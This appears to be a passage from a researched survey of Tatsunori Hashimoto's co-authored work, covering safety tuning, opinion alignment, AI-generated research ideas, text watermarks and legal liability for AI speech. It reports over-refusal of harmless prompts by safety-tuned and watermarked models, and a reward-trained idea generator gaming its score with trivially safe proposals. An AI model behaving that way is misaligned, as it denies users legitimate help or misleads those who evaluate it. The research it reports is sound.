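*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which Hashimoto co-authored, showed that a model trained only to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 of the Alpaca examples and gave it malicious requests. In a manual check, 44 of the first 50 responses were unsafe. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the training data. They took the questions for these examples from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals.

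Training on 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the responses much less harmful. Models trained on examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") still complied with harmful commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on commands. Even the model without safety training would reject a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but would write an argument for the same claim when told to. The tests covered only direct requests, and Bianchi and colleagues expected skilled attackers to get around the training.

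With 2,000 safety examples, the model became overcautious. The team gave it 50 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, and more than half of its replies were exaggeratedly cautious. This did not show up in its general scores. Its win rate on a portion of AlpacaEval was 33 percent, compared with 30 percent for the model without safety examples. A benchmark of ordinary requests contains too few such prompts for the refusals to change the average.

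An AI agent that refuses bad requests can still make a dangerous mistake on a legitimate task, such as sending money to the wrong account. Testing for such mistakes with real tools could cause that harm. ToolEmu, another 2023 project that Hashimoto co-authored, has a language model imitate the tools instead, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. A failure found this way is informative only if the real tool would have responded as the imitation did, so people have to check that the simulated responses are realistic.

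## Comparing language models with people: opinions and research ideas, 2023–2026

People who label data for a model often disagree, and a majority vote hides who disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) predicted how each annotator would label a new comment, so that developers could choose whose judgments a toxicity filter follows. When 18 moderators of online communities picked their own "juries" of annotators, 14 percent of the filter's decisions changed.

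Language models absorb the views of many people, including the writers of their training text and the annotators who supply feedback, but nobody selects whose views the models should represent. In 2023 Hashimoto and five colleagues measured whose views the models express.

### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put opinion survey questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to family life. Thousands of Americans answered each survey, and the team sorted the respondents into 60 demographic groups by traits such as age, income, religion and political party.

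A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who chose each answer. To get one for a model, the researchers showed it a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter being the next token. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1.

They compared two distributions by the Wasserstein distance (WD), the lowest cost of moving one onto the other, where moving everyone by one option costs 1. For a question with N options, the alignment score is

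1 − WD/(N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a question has four options, from A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all"), and everyone in a group chooses A. A model that always answers B is at a distance of 1 and scores 0.67, while one that always answers D is at a distance of 3 and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score.

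The score also penalizes certainty about divisive questions. If half the group chooses A and half chooses D, a model that puts all its probability on one answer scores 0.5, whichever answer it is. A model that gives all four answers equal probability scores 0.83.

None of the nine models matched the US public well. All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any model was, and most models were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback changed which groups OpenAI's models matched best:

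| Alignment score with | davinci (no human feedback) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Before tuning, the models best matched moderates and people with low incomes. The tuned models best matched liberals and people with high incomes. They also matched more educated people better than less educated ones. But text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci with every group in the table, though its scores fell less for liberals and people with high incomes.

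One reason is that, on most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas even people with the same politics disagree. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answers instead of the group's full range of answers, the model came close to matching liberals and moderates. They described the result as almost a caricature of those groups.

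The annotators described in an earlier OpenAI paper were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, which is consistent with the shift. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated the responses for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model showed no such shift, so human feedback doesn't always cause one.

Asking a model to speak for a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. The researchers took 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups often disagree, and told the model which group to represent in three ways: as its answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Nearly every model improved, but by about the same amount for most groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others. Even this modest improvement is overstated,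 because for each question the researchers counted whichever of the three prompts worked best, and a user without the survey answers couldn't know which one that was.

The models' leanings also varied by topic. For example, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on religion. The team defined consistency as the share of topics on which the group a model matched best was also its best match overall. The score was 0.58 for text-davinci-003 and at most 0.62 for any model. The team had no comparable figure for individual people, who can also be liberal on some topics and conservative on others.

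Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to treat these scores as a training target. They meant OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Better steering could also deepen polarization if models adopt the views of each user's group.

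### Opinions or option order?

The method assumes that a model chooses a letter because of the answer next to it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that the letter itself often matters more. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and all the models were biased toward the option labeled "A".

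To remove such biases, they asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. Models without instruction tuning then gave every option nearly equal probability, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more but still didn't resemble the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

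A model that splits its answers evenly favors none of them, but it will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If it gives each of four options 25 percent, its alignment score is 0.97 with a group that splits 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent, and 0.70 with a group that splits 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reran OpinionQA's surveys and found this pattern. The base models, which have had no feedback training, had seemed to best represent people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Within their categories, these groups' answers are closest to an even split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models had seemed to represent poorly, are furthest from it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the shift toward liberals could also be an artifact.

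Santurkar and colleagues had already checked for order effects by shuffling the options. Most scores fell slightly, but text-davinci-003 still scored 0.703 with Democrats and 0.656 with Republicans, a slightly wider gap than before. Shuffling doesn't by itself favor Democrats, since davinci scored 0.784 with them and 0.787 with Republicans. The overall trends also held when the researchers changed the instructions before the questions. The objection is therefore strong against claims about which groups the base models represent, but weaker against the finding that text-davinci-003 leaned liberal.

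Neither study tested what models say in conversation. Developers train chatbots to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet text-davinci-003 assigned a probability of only about 2 percent to the option to refuse. A user who raised the same issue in a chat might have gotten no opinion.

### Imitating a group

Measuring a model's opinions by its next-token probabilities can also make it look worse at imitating people than it is. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model how often the coin lands on heads and asked it to simulate a flip, but the probability it gave to "heads" was far from the one in the prompt. The model was much more accurate when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

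They then asked five models to imitate demographic groups on questions from OpinionQA, an international version of it, and a new survey about which books people would like to read. Their error measure is the share of answers that would have to change to make the model's distribution match the group's. GPT-4's error was 0.550 when they read its token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated the percentages. Giving every answer equal probability has an error of 0.363, so GPT-4 did worse than this baseline when measured by token probabilities, the method OpinionQA used. The 2023 study probably found a weak effect of prompting partly because of how it measured that effect.

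On the two surveys where the team also asked people to guess a group's answers, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people. Beating people is a low bar, because they are poor at guessing what members of the other party think, and nobody would replace an opinion poll with such guesses.

The models also relied on stereotypes. When told to answer as Democrats and asked how likely they were to read a given book, they answered "very likely" 25 percent of the time on average, while real Democrats did so 12 percent of the time. Showing the models a group's real answers to five similar questions made this gap much smaller. Simulated surveys therefore work better when the models are given some real survey data.

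### Political slant since 2025

Researchers have since applied OpinionQA to the reward models used in RLHF. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic groups rank in about the same order for every reward model tested. Similar training data could explain this, but so could the tendency of groups with evenly divided opinions to get high scores.

Studies using various methods have found that most leading models lean left of center, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Some evaluations found that xAI's Grok does too, but another found it was the only right-leaning model of eight.

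Some developers instead test whether a model treats both sides equally well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of whether a model engages with opposing political views in equal depth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

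The grader was a Claude model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. Llama 4's result changed the most. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral, helpful-looking reply that didn't do what the user had asked. These scores don't measure whether a model leans left of center, because a model can help both sides equally well and still answer a survey as a liberal would.

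*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that the measured political stance of GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 depends on whether researchers build the test prompts from templates or generate them entirely.

### Research ideas

Opinion questions have no correct answer, but people can test a research idea by trying it out. Hashimoto has co-authored three studies of AI-generated research ideas with Chenglei Si and Diyi Yang of Stanford, and each came closer than the last to testing the ideas this way.

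In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-processing researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts could no longer tell the AI ideas from the human ones.

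Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, reviewed the ideas without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. When Si picked the best AI ideas by hand instead of relying on the agent's ranking, they scored 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall.

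The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. Judging proposals is also hard. Reviewers agreed with each other on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and the best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53 percent of the time. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct, so it had few to choose from.

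In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
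|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but not that they were worse.

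Chance probably explains part of the drop. The 24 AI ideas started with an average effectiveness score of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas started slightly below the average for human ideas. Scores that are high or low by luck tend to move back toward the average when new reviewers score the ideas. This could account for at most 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness.

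Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while those who read the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. In six AI projects, the researchers who carried out the ideas had also replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion.

In the third study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the results of testing the models' own ideas. Their system turned each written idea into code, ran the experiment and returned a score. One task was to improve how a small model learns to solve math problems, and the other was to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in less time. In each round, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, some combining earlier successes and others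 meant to be entirely new.

| | Math accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best AI result within ten rounds | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human math result came from students in CS336, the course Hashimoto co-teaches. The AI narrowly beat them by simplifying the standard training method and carefully tuning its settings. On the second task, the best human solution was about nine times as fast as the AI's.

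Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen3-30B to propose ideas that score well. On the math task, the average score of its ideas rose from 25 to 34 percent, but the best idea in each round got no better. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero, so the model learned to propose simple changes that were sure to run. On the other task, two such changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. As in Hashimoto's work on worst-case error, the average was misleading, because the best idea matters most in research and it had not improved.

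Running code is now the most common way to test ideas in automated machine-learning research, according to the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026). By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas from 2024 are weak evidence about current models. The 2026 experiments used newer models but only small training runs, and Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning ideas work at larger scale.

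## Watermarks and liability for what a model says, 2023–2026

Readers may have no way to tell that a language model wrote a published text. Teachers and website moderators often want to know, and so do developers, who may want to keep such text out of their training data because of the feedback loops that Taori and Hashimoto studied. Kuditipudi, Thickstun, Hashimoto and a colleague (2023) designed a watermark for this purpose in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. A watermark is a hidden signal that a company adds while its model writes and can look for later. Theirs is distortion-free, meaning that it leaves the probability of every possible text unchanged when averaged over a secret key.

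### How the watermark works

A language model normally uses fresh random numbers to choose each token. With the watermark, the company takes these numbers from a secret key, which it shares with whoever will check texts later. The key is a long sequence of positions, and at each position it holds a random number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the model gives a token the probability p, the program computes

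−log(u)/p

for that token and all the others, then picks the token with the smallest result. This is exponential minimum sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already proposed for watermarks.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the key holds u = 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The values of −log(u)/p are 0.99 and 0.35, so the program picks the second token, which has the smaller value although it is less probable. Across all possible keys, the program still picks the first token exactly 70 percent of the time, because −log(u)/p follows an exponential distribution with rate p, and the chance that a token has the smallest value is proportional to its rate.

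The watermark can be detected because chosen tokens tend to have a high u. Someone with the key can look up the values of u without the model or the user's prompt. In text unrelated to the key, −log(u) averages 1. For a token chosen with the key, it averages p, the token's probability, so each token adds an expected signal of 1 − p. That is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.3 but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. Predictable text therefore carries little signal. If a question has one obvious answer, the model will give that answer whatever the key is, and no distortion-free watermark can mark it.

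Users crop and edit what they publish, so the part of the key that produced a given sentence is unknown. The detector compares blocks of the text with every stretch of the key and keeps the best match. One version also allows for inserted and deleted words.

A search this wide will always find a fairly good match by luck, so Kuditipudi and colleagues use a permutation test. The detector draws, say, 99 new random keys and repeats the search with each. If the text is unrelated to the real key, that key is just one of 100 random keys and has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the best match. If the real key beats the other 99, the p-value is 0.01. This reasoning holds for any text, so it needs no assumptions about how people write.

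Other watermarks of the time favored certain word sequences. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the preceding tokens to select a set of "green" tokens and made those more probable. Aaronson used them to generate the random numbers used to pick the next token. In both schemes, the same preceding tokens lead to the same preferences every time they appear. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed this by asking Alpaca-7B for 20 ideas for a paper title, using a version of Aaronson's scheme that looked back at one token. The same token separated all the items, so it kept producing the same random numbers and the list became repetitive. Looking back at more tokens makes this rarer, but then editing a single word disrupts the signal in several tokens after it.

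### What the watermark can detect

The team could detect the watermark in text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two models without instruction training, at p ≤ 0.01 from 35 tokens, even after randomly editing 40 to 50 percent of them. These figures are medians, so up to half of the texts gave weaker evidence.

The results for Alpaca-7B were much worse, with only about 25 percent of its answers to 200 instructions reaching the same threshold, although the typical answer had about 100 tokens. The average signal per token was 0.28, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca was made from. Most people use models that follow instructions, so Alpaca is the more relevant test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark did better on Alpaca, largely because it made the answers less predictable, which a distortion-free watermark can't do. People can also remove watermarks, so the absence of one doesn't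 prove that a person wrote the text.

Detection takes longer as the key grows because the detector has to try every stretch of it. But with a short key, the model soon reuses parts of it, and its answers become correlated with one another. To keep a set of answers nearly indistinguishable from ordinary ones, the key's length has to grow faster than the length of an answer times the square of the number of answers. For ten answers of 100 tokens, that product is 10,000. With the most robust version of the watermark, comparing one text with a key of 10,000 positions took about three seconds on a laptop. For a thousand answers, the product is 100 million, and one comparison would take about nine hours at the same speed. The team recommended a key of only 256 positions in practice because they saw no noticeable loss of quality, although the exact guarantee then covers at most 256 tokens.

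### Later research and use

*SimKey* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) keeps exponential minimum sampling but derives the key from the meaning of the preceding text. The key therefore tends to stay the same when a passage is paraphrased or translated, but to change when someone adds unrelated text. Without that change, a detector that tolerates edits might attribute to a company harmful words that someone else added to its model's text.

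A watermark may also affect how safely a model behaves. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark and one like Aaronson's on several instruction-tuned models. With either watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused many more harmless requests, while Qwen2-7B refused fewer of them but gave more unsafe answers. Best-of-n sampling with two to four watermarked answers largely undid the damage.

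This is consistent with the 2023 proof. If a watermark leaves every text's probability unchanged on average, it also leaves the average rate of unsafe answers unchanged. The shifts probably came from the particular keys used or from random numbers that repeated whenever the preceding words did. Verma and colleagues did not test the scheme that Hashimoto worked on, which avoids the repeated numbers but not the effect of a particular key. A company that used one unlucky key for a long time could still see its model's behavior change.

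Google had put its own text watermark, SynthID, into its Gemini chatbot by 2024. The European Union's AI Act, passed that year, requires companies to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable way where technically feasible. The act set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The feasibility condition matters for short factual answers, which may carry too little signal for any watermark that does not change the text's probabilities. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

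Hashimoto and his colleagues also used permutation to test whether a model had been trained on a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled orders. If the order is arbitrary, only a model trained on the published file should give that order a higher probability. The test can miss a model trained on the questions in a different order. It detected every benchmark that the team had inserted at least ten times in a small model's training data, but found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

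### Section 230 and the design of a system

A watermark can help show which company's model wrote a text, but not whether the company is legally responsible for it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines that question under US law. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely said that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who writes about trade secrets, had been liable for misappropriating them.

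A plaintiff must first overcome Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. Henderson and colleagues compared four system designs and argued that the law's protection depends on how a system produces its text.

A plain pretrained model writes new text by predicting likely words, so its developer would often have no immunity. The developer has a stronger claim to immunity when the model repeats a passage from its training data or the user's prompt.

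A system that only quotes existing sources is the most likely to be immune from liability, because courts have repeatedly protected the snippets in search results. But quotation can create a new falsehood. Google once answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do. The website's text was correct and the harm came from how Google presented it, so a court might deny immunity.

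Relying on quotation also raises copyright problems, which Hashimoto and others examined in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023). Copying is more likely to qualify as fair use under US law if it is transformative, and their experiments showed that models can produce text that isn't. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use on the facts before them, but one of them also ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

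A model with retrieval looks up sources and bases its answer on them. The answer resembles a search engine's summary, but the model can add a claim that none of the sources made, and a citation may make that claim more convincing. Immunity would depend on how much of the harmful content came from the sources.

Human feedback makes the question of immunity harder. If a company pays people to write or rate answers, the model's output looks more like the company's own speech, whereas ratings that users volunteer may count as content from others. Paying for feedback gives the company more control over quality but weakens its claim to immunity.

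### Proving a state of mind

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove the elements of a claim, which for speech usually include what the speaker knew or intended. In a defamation case, a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, while a private person must show at least negligence.

The standard is also high for speech that is integral to a crime, such as instructions that help someone commit murder. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the court allowed a claim against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had admitted for purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. Few AI companies would admit that. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack just by knowing that the group behind it used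 their services.

Wrongful death claims vary more. A Massachusetts court upheld a woman's conviction for manslaughter, which required proof of recklessness, after she pressured her boyfriend into suicide. But another court refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia that wrongly described a deadly mushroom as edible.

A language model has no intentions, and its developers usually don't know about a particular false sentence before it appears. Henderson and colleagues thought a company might be liable if it knew that its model kept repeating a specific falsehood and did nothing. Knowing that the model sometimes makes things up would probably not be enough, at least when the victim is a public figure, so in some cases nobody would be liable.

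### The incentive problem

These rules can penalize a company for trying to fix its model. A company whose system copies dangerous advice word for word may be immune, while a company that trains its model to avoid such advice may not be if the model still gets some answers wrong. The second company's corrections could also be used as evidence that it knew about the danger. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to stop the law from punishing services that moderate content, so this would bring that problem back.

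Broad liability also creates bad incentives. A developer can avoid defaming people by training a model to say only nice things about them, which is easier than making it accurate. The model would then omit damaging information even when it is true, such as the fact that someone is a sexual predator.

Henderson and colleagues therefore rejected both blanket immunity and broad liability. They argued that a good-faith effort to remove false speech shouldn't make a company liable if it wouldn't otherwise be liable for its system's design. For defamation, they would ask whether the company had followed standard practices for reducing false statements instead of looking for a state of mind. Companies that followed agreed best practices would get a safe harbor from liability. This would give developers a reason to improve their models. How well it worked would depend on who set the practices and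 how quickly they changed, because a weak standard would protect careless companies and an outdated one could reward methods that no longer work.

The legal scholar Jess Miers disagreed about immunity, arguing in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and other generative tools because their output derives from content others provided. Henderson and colleagues replied that such systems often create new content. Their reply is strongest when a model invents an accusation, because no outside author made the claim.

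Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh had earlier disputed the legal basis for protecting good-faith corrections. The relevant part of Section 230 covers the removal of obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable" material, and Candeub and Volokh read the last phrase narrowly. Henderson and colleagues read it as including defamation. Even on this broader reading, the provision fits a filter that blocks a false sentence better than it fits training that changes what a model writes, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that courts might not extend it that far.

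A technical remedy is to make models express doubt. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li, Hashimoto and colleagues judged a model's text by the forecasts that readers make from it. If readers are 60 percent sure of an answer, they should be right 60 percent of the time. The team sampled many answers to the same question, had another model summarize how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to reward text that led a reader to give the correct answer a high probability. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than an uncertain one. The model was much better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This helps a doctor weigh a diagnosis, but it does less to protect someone's reputation, because a false statement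 that a man has a 30 percent chance of being a robber can still harm him.

### The cases since 2023

Georgia radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge found that the journalist hadn't reasonably taken the claim as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own doubts. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth, as a public figure must show. This largely matches what Henderson and colleagues predicted, which was that a disclaimer would protect a company only if the reader understood that the output might be untrue, and that fault would be difficult to prove. But the ruling makes the incentive problem look less severe, because the judge counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors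 in its favor.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbot characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Henderson and colleagues had largely set product liability aside, noting that courts had not applied it to pure speech, and had doubted that courts would deny AI output constitutional protection. The case gave plaintiffs a way to focus on a chatbot's design instead of the state of mind behind its words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

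Matthew and Maria Raine took a similar approach in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they filed in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges defective design and negligence, and cites the warnings that OpenAI's moderation system generated about his messages as evidence that the company knew he was in danger. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The case shows why the incentive problem remains serious. A company needs monitoring to protect its users, but plaintiffs can use the records against it if it fails to act. A rule that protected every company with a monitoring system would be too broad, because it would also protect those that ignored the warnings.

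Many more suits followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company in the same week. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that this was practicing medicine without a license. If a court agrees, OpenAI couldn't defend itself simply by comparing ChatGPT to the mushroom encyclopedia, because the schedule was for one patient.

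Congress has considered more direct changes. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have settled the first question in the article by denying immunity for generative AI, but it did not pass. Lawmakers have since focused on children's online safety. A Senate committee advanced four proposals covering harms from AI chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed a package, which several senators called "toothless".
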